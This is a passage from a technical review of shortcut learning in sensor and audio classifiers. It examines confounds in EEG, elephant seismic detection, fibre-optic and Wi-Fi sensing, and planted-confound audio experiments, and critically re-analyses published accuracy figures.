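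That is true, but it doesn't answer the main criticism. If any set of numbers that separates the classes is enough for this stage to succeed, its success is not evidence that the features describe human vision. Recording time also separates the classes in these data, so features that encoded only recording time would have worked as well.

### Forty thousand pictures in random order

Classifiers may have scored at chance on 2,000 randomised photographs only because 2,000 were too few. To test this, Ahmed, Wilbur and two colleagues, all of whom had worked on Li's study, showed one man 40,000 photographs, 1,000 from each of forty classes (*Object classification from randomized EEG trials*). The recording took ten sessions of about six hours each over roughly half a year. Every run of 400 photographs contained ten from each class in random order.

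The design meets several of Palazzo's objections. In a pilot, the volunteer had found the rapid half-second sequence hard to attend to, so each photograph was shown for two seconds, followed by a one-second blank. He usually rested after about three runs. The researchers found a clear average response to the photographs at the back of the head in all 100 runs. But each run still lasted 20 minutes, well over the limit that Palazzo and colleagues recommend. The average response also shows only that he was looking at the screen, and can't establish whether he was thinking about what he saw.

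The best of eight classifiers, a compact convolutional network called EEGNet, identified the class 7.0% of the time. Li's convolutional network reached 5.1% and a support vector machine 5.0%. These figures are low, but with 40,000 recordings they are clearly above the 2.5% expected from guessing, so EEG contains some information about a picture's class that doesn't depend on the order of the stimuli. Spampinato's LSTM scored 2.2% and EEG-ChannelNet 2.5%, no better than guessing.

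More data of the same kind would probably not have helped these classifiers much. EEGNet's accuracy rose from 3.8% with a tenth of the recordings to 7.4% with half of them and then levelled off. Discarding the 2% of recordings with the largest voltage swings, which come from movement and tense facial muscles, raised accuracy only to 7.3%. Fewer classes made the task easier. The support vector machine reached 70.8% on the most distinguishable pair, compared with 50% for guessing, but the researchers picked that pair by its score on the same data, which somewhat inflates the figure.

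Ahmed and colleagues also pooled Li's six randomised recordings, trained on five people and tested on the sixth. The best accuracy was 3.6%. Real information about the pictures barely carries over from one person to another, so the fall to chance when Li's team held out whole people from Spampinato's data is weak evidence of a shortcut. The arbitrary labels and the change of class order are much better evidence.

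The researchers conclude that high accuracy on this task is infeasible with the methods then in standard use. Their data support this conclusion for the classifiers they trained, using the first half-second of each response from one man. They did not filter the recordings, so they did not test EEG-ChannelNet in the 55–95 Hz band where it had done best. Random order removes any link between slow drift and class, but the drift remains as noise and may make a faint signal hard for a network to learn. Running EEG-ChannelNet on a filtered version of these 40,000 recordings would be an easy way to test Palazzo's claim about fast activity, because the data are public.

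### Checking other EEG studies

In 2021, Ahmed and colleagues cited 21 later papers that used Spampinato's dataset. The problem extends beyond that dataset. Li and colleagues checked 122 papers that classify EEG recordings for two faults. A study is contaminated if its test recordings come from the same block as training recordings of the same class, or were made close to them in time. It is also contaminated if the training and test sessions present the classes in the same order.

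About a third of the papers appeared free of both faults, and another third appeared to have at least one. Li and colleagues could not judge the remaining third from what the papers reported. Palazzo and colleagues object that Li's team did not say which papers fell into which group, so nobody can check the count without repeating the survey. A randomised design protects a study from this confound, but readers can rely on it only if the researchers publish the order of the stimuli and explain how they divided the recordings.

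## Seismic, fibre and Wi-Fi sensors moved to new places

A vibration sensor in the ground or a Wi-Fi receiver in a room stays where engineers install it, unlike an EEG cap, which moves with the volunteer. Every signal it records has passed through the surrounding soil or reflected off the room's walls. Classifiers for such sensors usually lose accuracy in a new place. This may be because the target signal itself has changed, as with the worn bearings in cold oil, rather than because the classifier learned a shortcut.

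For vibration in the ground, the recorded energy at frequency *f* is roughly

*Y*(*f*) = *G*(*f*) *S*(*f*) + *N*(*f*)

where *S* is the footstep, *G* is the effect of the ground between the foot and the sensor, and *N* is all other vibration. This is the equation for speech again, with the ground in place of the room and microphone. Moving to a new site changes both *G* and *N*. A change in *G* reshapes the footsteps themselves, while a classifier that uses the site as a shortcut may have learned to recognise it from either *G* or *N*.

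### Elephant footsteps in Sri Lanka

Encounters between people and wild elephants in Sri Lanka led to the deaths of 807 people and 2,631 elephants from 2010 to 2019, according to Wijayaraja, Wijekoon and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Long Range Detection of Elephants Using Seismic Signals*. They built a sensor that could warn villages of approaching elephants. Its geophone produces a voltage proportional to how fast the ground moves. An elephant's stomp 40 metres away moves the ground at about 17 micrometres per second and produces only 1.5 millivolts, so an amplifier strengthens the signal before a microcontroller digitises it.

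Three members of the team then automated the recognition of footsteps (Wijayaraja, Wijekoon and Wijesundara (2025), in *Event Detection and Classification for Long Range Sensing of Elephants*). Their program first detects sudden vibrations by dividing the average energy in a short window by the average in a window about five times as long. This ratio stays low during steady noise and rises when there is a footstep. If it stays above a threshold for 75 to 355 milliseconds, the program extracts a 216-millisecond event. In a check against video, the program found all ten footsteps in a short recording, though it merged two of them with other vibrations.

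The program describes each event with nine features: its length, its strongest frequency, the number of times the signal crosses zero, four measures of similarity to a verified elephant footstep, and two statistics on the spread of its values. A support vector machine (SVM) and a small neural network learned to classify events from these features.

The elephants in the training data were three partly tamed animals at an orphanage in Pinnawala, and the other events were people and a motorcycle on a university campus in Malabe. A second version of the training set added cattle from a paddy field at Naula, where wind and moving grass created noise. For the field tests, Wijayaraja and colleagues used elephants on another path at the orphanage, wild elephants in a national park, and a mixture of wild elephants from two parks and a settlement. All the non-elephant events in these tests were people,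 cattle and the occasional dog at Naula.

| Test | SVM | Network trained without cattle | Network trained with cattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data | 99% without cattle, 90% with | 100% | 100% |
| Partly tamed elephants on another path | 80% | 78% | 70% |
| Wild elephants in their habitat | 73% | 56% | 66% |
| Wild elephants in parks and near people | 70% | 60% | 64% |

Wijayaraja and colleagues summarise the SVM's accuracy as 99% in controlled environments, but that figure comes from cross-validation on the training data. Accuracy was 80% on a test with elephants from another path at the same orphanage and non-elephants from Naula.

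The SVM has only one figure for each field test because the published scores are identical for the two training sets. They match for all five kinds of SVM, in all three tests, for both accuracy and F1. The researchers suggest that an SVM depends on a few borderline examples and is therefore less sensitive to changes in the data. But adding cattle changed the SVM's score on held-out data by nine percentage points, so thirty exact matches in the field are hard to believe. More likely, the same results appear twice, in which case the SVM scores cannot show whether examples with wind noise helped.

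The network's scores do differ, and Wijayaraja and colleagues suggest that the wind in the cattle recordings helped it to generalise. The published accuracy *a* and F1 score *F* allow a closer look. F1 is twice the number of correctly identified elephants, divided by that same quantity plus all the errors. Correctly identified elephants, as a share of all test events, are therefore

*F*(1 − *a*) / [2(1 − *F*)]

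In the wild-habitat test, adding cattle to the training set reduced the share of elephants correctly identified from about 27% to 20%, while the share of non-elephants correctly rejected rose from about 29% to 46%. The same happened in the other two tests. The network had become more likely to answer "not an elephant", so it missed more elephants. Adding non-elephants to any training set tends to have this effect, and the cattle came from the same field as the non-elephants in the tests. The ten-point gain is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to ignore wind.

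By the same calculation, one of the other SVMs correctly rejected about 57% of all events in the wild-habitat test as non-elephants. Always answering "not an elephant" would therefore have scored at least 57%, compared with 56% for the network trained without cattle.

### Different sites for elephants and everything else

No site in the study provided both elephant and non-elephant events. The elephant events came from Pinnawala, Kawudulla, Minneriya and Somawathiya, and the non-elephant events came from Malabe and Naula. A classifier could have learned to distinguish orphanage ground from campus ground without learning anything about elephants. Wijayaraja and colleagues do not report a test for this.

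The amplifier settings are also a confound. The elephant recordings in the training data were made at three settings, labelled S0 to S2, while every non-elephant recording was made at a fourth, S3. The team normalised the amplitude of the signal patterns, which removes differences in loudness. But a weakly amplified signal has coarser digital steps, and a strongly amplified one contains more background vibration, so the classifier may still have been able to detect the setting.

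Setting and class are still linked in the first field test, where the elephants have setting S1, but not in the other two, where both classes have S3. Accuracy was highest in the first test, as one would expect if the classifiers used the link. But the wild elephants were also up to 140 metres away, often in wind, and their footsteps were harder to label. Distance alone can have a large effect. Wijayaraja and colleagues cite a study of African elephants in which accuracy was 80% to 90% at 100 metres and 73% at 150 metres.

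Even the network's most useful features are ambiguous. In a feature attribution analysis, the number of zero crossings and one of the similarity measures mattered most. Elephant footsteps have a frequency of about 20 Hz, which gives roughly nine zero crossings in a 216-millisecond event. The windy sites also had a noise peak near 55 Hz, which would give about 24. Wijayaraja and colleagues filtered this peak out, but any remaining noise would change the count, so a classifier could use zero crossings to detect elephants, wind or both.

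The strongest frequency was influential only when the training data contained no cattle. Cattle footsteps at Naula sometimes had frequencies as low as an elephant's, and Wijayaraja and colleagues suspect that wet soil was the cause. If so, a classifier that used frequency would fail there even though it had not learned a shortcut, because the soil had made cattle footsteps resemble an elephant's.

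The study therefore shows that the classifiers could have used a site shortcut, but not that they did. Recording a person and a cow on the orphanage path would be a good test. If the classifiers had learned to recognise the orphanage's ground or amplifier settings, they would label many of the person's and cow's footsteps as an elephant's.

### Walking and cycling over a buried cable

Distributed acoustic sensing turns an optical fibre into a long row of vibration sensors. A device at one end sends laser pulses down the fibre, and tiny irregularities in the glass scatter some of the light back. The delay before the light returns shows where it was scattered. A footstep above the cable strains the fibre, slightly changing its length and refractive index. This shifts the phase of the light returning from that point. The device tracks these shifts over time at every position along the cable.

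The fibre moves with the soil around it, so the soil's hardness, moisture and temperature affect the signal by changing how vibration travels. A deeper or sheathed cable receives less vibration. *Intelligent Travel Activity Monitoring* (Zhong, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) cites tests with road vehicles in which such factors changed the signal-to-noise ratio by more than 3 decibels, or a factor of two.

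Zhong and colleagues recorded two people walking and cycling at two places in England. They collected 1,085 usable recordings at Redfields Lane, in the south, and 122 on one road and 126 on another at Cellarhead Junction, north of Birmingham. Their network classified each recording as walking or cycling.

Accuracy was above 90% when the training and test recordings came from the same area. It fell to about 40% (36.6% in the more precise results) when the network was trained at Redfields Lane and tested at Cellarhead. For training on one Cellarhead road and testing on the other, the paper reports an accuracy of about 60% in one place and 76% in another.

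On a two-class task with equally common classes, a classifier whose features had lost all connection with the class would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 37% is well below that, which suggests that the classifier's answers still depend on the class but in the wrong direction. Reversing every answer would give 63%. In the earlier example of wet ground, accuracy fell to 10% for this reason when most targets were on dry ground. Something similar could have happened here if, for example, the team had cycled in the morning and walked in the afternoon at one site and done the opposite at the other, but they do not report the order.

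The 37% score could also be due to class imbalance or chance. If 63% of the test recordings were of walking, a network that always answered "cycling" would score 37%. Zhong and colleagues do not give the number of recordings in each class at Cellarhead. Guessing would score this low about 15% of the time if they tested only on the fifth of the recordings they had set aside (about 24), and about once in 400 tries if they tested on all 122. Neighbouring recordings probably resemble each other, which would make a chance result more likely than either estimate.

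The two sites differed in many ways. The team recorded at Redfields Lane on a clear, dry day in July, over an existing cable about 20 centimetres deep. At Cellarhead they recorded under cloud in March, over a new, sheathed cable 50 centimetres deep and farther from the road. Cycling still produced stronger signals at Cellarhead, where peaks reached 2, compared with less than 1 at Redfields Lane.

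They also took 500 samples per second at Redfields Lane and 750 at Cellarhead, so each 512-sample input to the network covered just over a second at one site and about two-thirds of a second at the other. They describe no correction for this. To the network, a 30 Hz vibration at Cellarhead would look just like a 20 Hz vibration at Redfields Lane. This mismatch could have lowered accuracy even if the soil, weather and cables had been identical, and it would be neither a shortcut nor a change in the physical signal. Resampling the recordings to a common rate and repeating the test would show how much the mismatch affected accuracy.

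After fine-tuning on a few recordings from Cellarhead, a network first trained at Redfields Lane reached 86% at distinguishing walking from cycling at the new site, so the deeper cable had not hidden the target signal. But this result does not show which of the other two explanations is right, because fine-tuning could equally have replaced an old shortcut, adjusted the network to a changed signal, or introduced a new shortcut that works at Cellarhead.

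High scores from a single site are common in fibre-sensing research. Shi and Zong (2025), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning Methods for Distributed Acoustic Sensing*, report 95.8% accuracy in telling slope failures from vehicles and other noise along a Swiss railway. They expanded 1,491 images of the signal to 22,365 by changing brightness, contrast and colour and adding blur, and apparently divided them into training and test sets afterwards. If so, nearly every test image had altered copies in the training set, and the score is weak evidence of how well the method would classify new events, even on the same slope.

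### Wi-Fi in an unfamiliar room

Wi-Fi devices split their signal into many narrow frequency channels called subcarriers. The room alters each one, and a receiver must correct for this to decode a message, so every transmission begins with a known pattern. Comparing the received pattern with the known one gives the strength and phase of each subcarrier. These measurements are called channel state information (CSI). They change when people move in the room, and a classifier can use the changes to predict what the people are doing.

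The signal reaches the receiver along many paths, some direct and others by way of walls, furniture and people. If path *k* has strength *a*ₖ and delay *τ*ₖ, the channel at frequency *f* is

*H*(*f*) = Σ *a*ₖ exp(−2π*i* *f* *τ*ₖ)

At 5 GHz the wavelength is about 6 centimetres, so a signal that reinforces another will cancel it if its path becomes 3 centimetres longer. Moving a cupboard can therefore change the CSI of an empty room.

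The room also changes the effect of the person. Let *R* be the sum of all the paths that avoid the person and *P* the sum of those that involve them. Most classifiers use only the strength of the signal, whose square is

|*R* + *P*|² = |*R*|² + |*P*|² + 2|*R*||*P*| cos *θ*

where *θ* is the phase difference between *R* and *P*. Suppose *R* has a strength of 10 and *P* a strength of 1. In a room where they are in phase, the person raises the total to 11. In another room, where they are exactly out of phase, the same person in the same posture lowers it to 9. A classifier that had learned to rely only on the effect of the person could then give the wrong answer, even with no confound in its training data.

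Researchers have tried to avoid this by measuring the slight frequency shift in waves reflected from a moving body, which stationary objects do not produce. In 2022 the developers of SHARP, a system based on these shifts, reported an average accuracy of 95% and described it as independent of the room. Cominelli, Gringoli and Restuccia (2023), in *Exposing the CSI*, tested SHARP on new recordings from a laboratory, a cluttered office and a large hall. With the same person in the same room, it recognised five activities with almost 90% accuracy at best. In a new room, it did only slightly better than guessing at best.

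They point out that SHARP's developers had used rooms of similar size. The failure also has a physical cause. The frequency shift depends on how fast each reflected path gets longer or shorter, which depends on where the person walks relative to the devices and the walls. Removing the fixed background therefore does not make the movement look the same in every room.

Tanaka, Funakoshi and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of Practicality for CSI Sensing Utilizing Machine Learning*, found a similar drop in accuracy when classifying people as standing, sitting or lying down. They kept the router and antennas at the same height and distance apart in two rooms. Their two best models scored 85% and 86% in the room where they were trained, but 32% and 30% in the other, below the 33% expected from guessing.

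The errors were systematic. One of those models correctly classified 93% of the sitting samples, 4% of the standing ones and none of the lying ones, and must have labelled about 280 of the 300 samples "sitting". The measurements as a whole had evidently shifted to one side of the model's decision boundaries. Either a new background or a change in how a body affects the signal could cause this.

### Recent cross-room results

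Guarino, Nascita and colleagues (2026), in *XAI2CSI*, trained a convolutional network on recordings of four activities and an empty room from the collection by Cominelli and colleagues. When the training data included every person, room and receiver position, accuracy was 88% to 98%. When they left the office out of training and tested on it, accuracy was at most 28%, where guessing would give 20%. They also studied these failures with feature attribution, which a later section examines.

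The high scores also warrant caution, because each activity in each session is one continuous 80-second recording, and Guarino and colleagues trained on the first 80% of every recording and tested on the rest. The network could therefore succeed by recognising the recording rather than the activity, as in the EEG experiments with one block per class.

One result from a single room suggests that recording conditions affected the network's answers. Guarino and colleagues trained the network on recordings of two people in the laboratory and tested it on recordings of a third. With signal strength alone or phase alone as input, it often misclassified the empty room as occupied. The change of person cannot explain errors on an empty room, and Cominelli and colleagues had not moved the transmitter or receivers between sessions. Something else about the recording must have changed, such as the state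 of the devices or the position of a chair. With strength and phase combined, the network recognised the empty room almost perfectly, though it still had trouble with some activities.

Cominelli and colleagues found that SHARP's accuracy fell about as much when they tested it on the same person in the same room a few hours or a day later as when they tested it on a different person. Some of the apparent failure to generalise to new people may therefore come from the passage of time.

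The best recent results for new places range from very good to modest, depending largely on how hard the test is. *WISE-HAR* (2026) reports a loss of only 1% to 2% in new scenarios, where it says most systems lose 20% to 30%. But it used only 400 distinct samples of three activities, probably from a few people. *Beyond Physical Labels* (2026) presents a gesture recogniser called GesFi and tests it while other people moved about freely. GesFi scored 62.9% under familiar conditions and 39.7% when its training data came from a different collection. It was the best of five methods in both tests, and the next best scored 32.7% on the harder one.

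In October 2026, Eckhoff, Kang and colleagues reported in *UniCSI Towards a Universal Wi-Fi CSI Encoder for Ubiquitous Human Sensing* that a network that accepts CSI from many kinds of device transferred better than networks that first convert every recording to a fixed format. On difficult tests with new rooms or people, the fixed-format networks fell towards chance, while theirs kept working. If forcing recordings into one format damages the signal, some earlier failures may have come from processing rather than shortcuts, much like the mismatch in sampling rates at Cellarhead.

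A new person can reduce accuracy as much as a new room. In *FuseFi*, Dong, Yang and Srivastava (2026) recognised activities with 96.9% accuracy when they mixed recordings from all eight people before splitting them into training and test sets, but with 41.6% when they held out one person at a time. Retraining only the network's last layer, on five four-second windows of each activity from the new person, raised accuracy to 91.3%. The network's features could therefore still separate the new person's activities, and the failure was mainly in mapping those features to labels. However, if the five windows came from the same continuous recordings as the test windows, the new layer could have learned to recognise those recordings.

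### Separating a learned confound from a changed signal

A new place can lower accuracy by hiding the target signal, by changing it, or by breaking a shortcut. Retraining at the new place helps to identify the first of these. Engineers need three accuracies, all from grouped splits: *A*ₒ for training and testing at the old site, *A*ₘ for the old classifier moved to the new site, and *A*ₙ for a classifier trained and tested at the new site. The total loss is then

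*A*ₒ − *A*ₘ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₙ) + (*A*ₙ − *A*ₘ)

If both sites provide enough training data and neither has a confound of its own, the first bracket measures how much harder the task is at the new site, for example because the elephants are farther away. The second measures how badly the old rule fits the new site. In the fibre study, the fine-tuned network's 86% suggests that nearly all the loss is in the second bracket, although the study's random splits make this uncertain.

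A rule that fits poorly at a new site may be a shortcut, or it may be a sound rule for a signal that has changed. A target-removed test at the old site can provide evidence of a shortcut. For elephants, the test would train a classifier on the quiet stretches between events and check whether it can tell the elephant sites from the others. For the fibre, it would use the seconds when nobody was near the cable.

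A test on quiet stretches misses the ground's effect *G*, which appears only when something moves, just as a test on silence misses a microphone's effect on the voice. If every elephant walks on soft soil and every person on hard soil, a classifier can use the softness of the soil as a shortcut, and the quiet stretches may contain no trace of it. Recording non-targets where the targets were recorded covers both *G* and *N*, so recordings of a person on the orphanage path would be a very useful addition to the elephant data.

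If engineers cannot return to the old site, they can change one part of the equation on a computer. They can change only *N* by adding quiet recordings from one site to footsteps from another. The added noise must be no stronger than the noise already there, or it may drown the footsteps, as the loudest noise in the dementia experiments probably drowned the speech. To change only *G*, they can drop the same weight at the same distance from the sensor at both sites and compare the recordings to estimate how the sites differ. A filter based on that estimate can make footsteps from the campus resemble footsteps on the orphanage path. If the classifier then labels the filtered human footsteps "elephants", it was relying on the ground. Any mixing of Wi-Fi signals has to use phase as well as strength, because *R* and *P* interfere.

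| Check | Shortcut | Changed target signal | Hidden target signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new classifier at the new site | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy stays low |
| Classify old recordings that contain no target | Above chance if the confound is in the background | At chance | At chance |
| Record non-targets at the old target site | Many false alarms | Few false alarms | Few false alarms |
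| Give old recordings a new background of equal strength | Errors follow the background | Little change | Little change |

The mix of classes at the new site also needs checking, because it can change accuracy even when the classifier and the signal stay the same. Suppose a detector finds 90% of elephants and correctly rejects 60% of other events. Its accuracy is 75% when half of the events are elephants, but 63% when a tenth are. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this problem. It also reveals a classifier that gives the same answer to almost everything, like the one that labelled nearly every posture as sitting.

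More than one cause can operate at once. The wild elephants in Sri Lanka were often far away, walked on different soil, and were recorded at an amplifier setting that the training data included only for people, cattle and a motorcycle. To separate these causes convincingly, the team would need to change one at a time, starting with the amplifier setting because it is the easiest. They could record the same partly tamed elephants on the same path at setting S3. If the classifiers then missed many of them, neither distance nor soil could be the reason.

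## Experiments that plant a shortcut in sound and accelerometer data

Nobody knows whether the elephant classifiers relied on footsteps, soil or amplifier settings, so if a detection method identified the amplifier, nobody could check whether it was right. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a confound themselves, because they then know what it is, which class it goes with and often where it lies in each recording. They can also train a second classifier on similar data without the confound.

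In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) planted coughs in a collection of emotional speech. They added one of 40 recorded coughs at a random moment to every "happy" utterance and left the angry, sad and neutral ones unchanged. The AUROC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. Because the researchers knew where each cough was, they could check whether an explanation of the classifier's output pointed to it.

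When the correct explanation is unknown, researchers often judge an explanation by silencing the moments it ranks highest and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. The same team checked this measure against known answers, using a network that counted kick drums in synthetic drum sequences. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, scored best on the silencing measure but worst when compared with the actual times of the kicks.

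Planting a confound ensures that it is in the data, but the classifier may not rely on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also makes this distinction. A planting experiment therefore needs to test the classifier on data where the relationship between the confound and the label has changed. Otherwise, a detection method could be penalized for missing a shortcut that the classifier never learned.

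### Laughter, wind and ticking clocks

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, planted confounds by choosing recordings instead of mixing sounds. They used AudioSet Strong, a collection of real-world clips in which annotators marked when each sound occurs. Their classifiers had to distinguish applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. The researchers paired each target with a background sound that sometimes accompanies it.

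For each pair, they built two datasets with 500 clips per class. Every clip of the target class contained the paired sound in the confounded dataset, and none did in the clean one. The other four classes had the same clips in both datasets, without the paired sound. For example, in the confounded applause dataset, every clip that contained laughter belonged to the applause class.

They trained a separate classifier on each of the ten datasets and tested it on clean and confounded clips. Each classifier was a small network on top of a frozen, pretrained audio encoder. Each score below is the average of the recall for the target class and the recall for all other clips together, so guessing would give 0.5.

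| Target and paired sound | Trained clean, tested clean | Trained clean, tested confounded | Trained confounded, tested confounded | Trained confounded, tested clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.899 | 0.801 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Dog, clock | 0.856 | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.797 |
| Bird, wind | 0.762 | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car, male speech | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.847 | 0.579 |

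When tested on data from the same collection, classifiers scored higher with the confounded data than with the clean data for every target except dogs. When the paired sound was missing, the confounded classifiers lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy on each of those four targets. The dog classifier did about equally well with and without a clock, so Bolaños and colleagues concluded that it had not learned the shortcut.

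Recall on the target sounds fell by twice as much as the scores in the table, because the target clips count for half the score and the non-target clips were identical in both tests. For liquids, recall must have fallen by about 54 percentage points. Yet the liquid classifier had gained only 0.018 from the confound in the same-collection comparison, so a classifier can rely heavily on a shortcut even when its gain there is small.

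Some of the other losses may have come from differences between the clips. The bird clips without wind were different recordings, not the windy ones with the wind removed, and may have been harder to classify. The clean-trained bird classifier also did better on the windy clips, by 0.083, although none of its training clips contained wind. Subtracting that from the confounded classifier's loss of 0.176 leaves 0.093. The clean-trained applause classifier did worse on the clips with laughter, so the same correction raises the applause loss from 0.075 to 0.173. The corrected losses are 0.268 for liquids, 0.124 for cars and 0.029 for dogs. With only about 50 test clips per class, the evidence for the wind shortcut is the least secure of the four.

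### From a masked clip to a named sound

The shifted test revealed which classifiers had learned a shortcut. Bolaños and colleagues then tried to identify the shortcuts without using that knowledge. Their method needs only the classifier's outputs, not its internal workings:

1. Cut a clip into segments of a tenth of a second, silence random groups of them, and run the classifier on each altered version.
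2. Train a random forest to predict the classifier's output from the pattern of silenced segments. Its importance scores show which moments mattered.
3. Keep the most important tenth of the clip and silence the rest.
4. Ask six audio language models, which take sound as input and produce text, to describe what remains.
5. Give each model's descriptions of 30 clips per class to a text-only language model, and ask it for five sounds that recur in that class but not in the others.
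6. Keep a sound only if it emerges from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio models.

This procedure identified three of the four learned shortcuts. It found laughter for applause with five of the six models, male speech for cars with five, and "speaking" for liquids with four. For birds, it produced only "continuous sound", so someone would have to listen to the clips to recognise the wind. Audio Flamingo Next identified the wind, but the rule requiring three models excluded its answer. Alone, it gave the expected answer in all ten cases, but an engineer could not have known in advance which model to trust.

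The method never identified the paired sound as a shortcut for the five clean-trained classifiers or the dog classifier trained with clocks, so it raised no false alarms in this sense. With only six cases, though, a true false-alarm rate of 39% would still produce none about one time in 20. The clean-trained classifiers were also an easy check, because the clips used to explain them apparently did not contain the paired sound.

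The method selects moments, so if people laugh while others clap, the selected moment contains both sounds. An audio model's output could then include laughter even if the classifier had used only the clapping. A harder check would be to apply the method to the clean-trained applause classifier with clips that contain laughter. If the output still included laughter, its appearance would not be evidence of a shortcut.

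The clean applause classifier also produced "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise", which do not count as false alarms under the study's definition. Half of the 30 clips contained music, and Bolaños and colleagues suggest that a fragment of music cut off by silence can sound like a beep. Crowd noise could be a real shortcut, since 21 of the clips had crowd-related labels. A shifted test with applause from a single person would help determine whether it is.

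### Why a classifier may ignore a correlation

The clock was as reliable a cue as the laughter, since each was in every clip of its target class and no others. Bolaños and colleagues do not explain why the dog classifier ignored the clock. Ticking is usually quiet and brief, and their network averages its features over the whole clip, so barking may have been easier to use.

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested how a shortcut's difficulty affects whether a network relies on it. They stacked two small pictures. The lower one, a coat or a dress, was the intended cue, and the upper one matched the class perfectly in the training data. One network was trained with a handwritten 0 or 1 as the upper picture, and another with an aeroplane or a car. Both scored over 99% on ordinary held-out pictures. When the upper picture was blanked out, the first network's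 accuracy fell to 50.8%, close to chance, while the second's was still about 99%.

They measured difficulty by the number of network layers needed before a picture's class becomes clear. The averages were 2.2 for the digits, 3.9 for the clothes and 6.8 for the aeroplanes and cars, so the network used whichever picture was easier. A similar comparison could explain the dog result. If the same network often failed to distinguish clips with a clock from clips without one, the ticking was probably too hard to use.

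A network can also prefer the less reliable of two cues when the more reliable one is harder to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish predictivity, how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, how easily a network can extract it. In one set of experiments, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but they made the shortcut 64 times stronger in the input. Networks with nonlinear hidden layers relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and this bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear networks showed little of it.

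This qualifies the earlier wet-ground example, in which the best classifier relied on the more reliable cue. A trained network may rely on the hiss of a wet road because it is loud, even when a quiet target signal is more reliable. It may also not use a confound that is perfectly reliable but faint.

The number of recordings that share a feature matters too. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks, whose training they could analyse exactly. They split the network's output into separate patterns. The error in pattern *i* shrinks during training in proportion to

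exp(−*η λ*ᵢ *t*)

where *t* is the training time, *η* is the learning rate and *λ*ᵢ is the strength of the pattern in the data. Patterns from larger groups of recordings have a larger *λ*, so the network learns them sooner.

Larger groups can keep their advantage after training, and the advantage is greater when recordings within each group vary more. In the simplest case, each group lies in its own direction at a distance of 1 from the origin. If *p* is the group's share of the data and *v* is the variance within groups, the network gives that direction a weight of *p*/(*v* + *p*). With the shares from the wet-ground example, 45% for wet targets and 5% for dry ones, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05 when the variance is 1, but 0.98 and 0.83 when it is 0.01.

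*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that, in experiments with artificial features, networks retained a spurious feature even after they had fully learned the core one. A classifier that scores well on a shifted test may therefore still contain the confound in its internal features, even if its decisions no longer depend on it.

### Background sounds that change between examples and test

A classifier can also pick up a confound after its main training, from the few examples that introduce a new class. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) studied this in few-shot classification, where the classifier receives one or five labelled clips of each of five new classes and then classifies other clips of those classes. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

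They combined target sounds from existing collections with unrelated backgrounds, giving each of 38 target classes four possible backgrounds. Pigs, for example, appeared with church bells, idling engines, rain or sirens. To mix a target sound *x*ₜ with a background *x*ᵦ, they measured the loudness of each in decibels, *L*ₜ and *L*ᵦ, and calculated

*x* = *x*ₜ + *α* · 10^((*L*ₜ − *L*ᵦ − 8)/20) · *x*ᵦ

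With *α* at 1, the background is always 8 decibels quieter than the target. If the target starts at −20 decibels and the background at −26, the formula multiplies the background by about 0.79, which lowers it to −28. Annotators discarded mixtures in which the background was inaudible, drowned out the target or resembled it too closely. This left 16,378 of about 50,000 clips.

Both tests used the same target classes. In the matched test, the labelled examples and the new clips of a class shared backgrounds. In the shifted test, the researchers changed the pairings, so a background heard with one class might appear with another. The table gives accuracy for some of the methods with five examples per class.

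| Audio network | Few-shot method | Matched | Shifted | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Baseline | 75.8% | 63.1% | 12.7 |
| Small convolutional network | DN4 | 80.6% | 72.6% | 7.9 |
| Small convolutional network | BD-CSPN | 48.4% | 47.4% | 1.0 |
| ResNet-12 | R2D2 | 79.6% | 66.2% | 13.4 |
| ResNet-12 | DN4 | 84.1% | 78.4% | 5.7 |
| AudioMAE (pretrained) | HELA-VFA | 93.6% | 75.0% | 18.6 |
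| CLAP (pretrained) | Prototypes | 95.3% | 87.0% | 8.3 |
| CLAP (pretrained) | Proto-LP | 97.4% | 95.7% | 1.8 |

With the small network, the baseline, which trains a new final layer on the examples, lost the most accuracy. DN4, which compares short pieces of sound instead of one summary of each clip, was the most accurate method in the shifted test. BD-CSPN lost only one point, but its accuracy was already low.

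Larger networks did not solve the problem. With each of the four large pretrained networks in the main comparison, HELA-VFA lost the most, between 13.7 and 18.6 points, and Proto-LP lost the least, between 1.5 and 2.6. Proto-LP classifies all the new clips together, using the similarities between them, which may be impractical for a detector that receives one recording at a time. Proto-LP also depends on a good network, and it lost 11.1 points with the speech network wav2vec 2.0.

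Abu Ayoub and colleagues attribute the losses to changes in the length of each clip's embedding vector. Adding a background shortened the embeddings considerably but barely changed their direction. If length is the cause, methods that compare only directions should lose less. The evidence for this is mixed, because Baseline++, which compares directions, lost 8.7 points on CLAP, slightly more than the ordinary baseline. Both tests also used clips with backgrounds, so a shortening common to all backgrounds cannot explain the difference between their results. The small changes in direction may matter more than the researchers suggest.

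Another test used new clips with no background. Accuracy was higher than with changed backgrounds but lower than with matching ones, so the matching backgrounds had probably helped the classifiers, as a shortcut would.

Giving the classifier more examples usually widened the gap. The baseline on the small network lost 6.7 points with one example per class and 12.7 with five. Abu Ayoub and colleagues suggest that extra examples reinforce the reliance on backgrounds. The sampling could also contribute. If each clip's background is chosen at random from the four for its class, a single example has the same background as a new clip from the same class 25% of the time, while at least one of five examples does 76% of the time.

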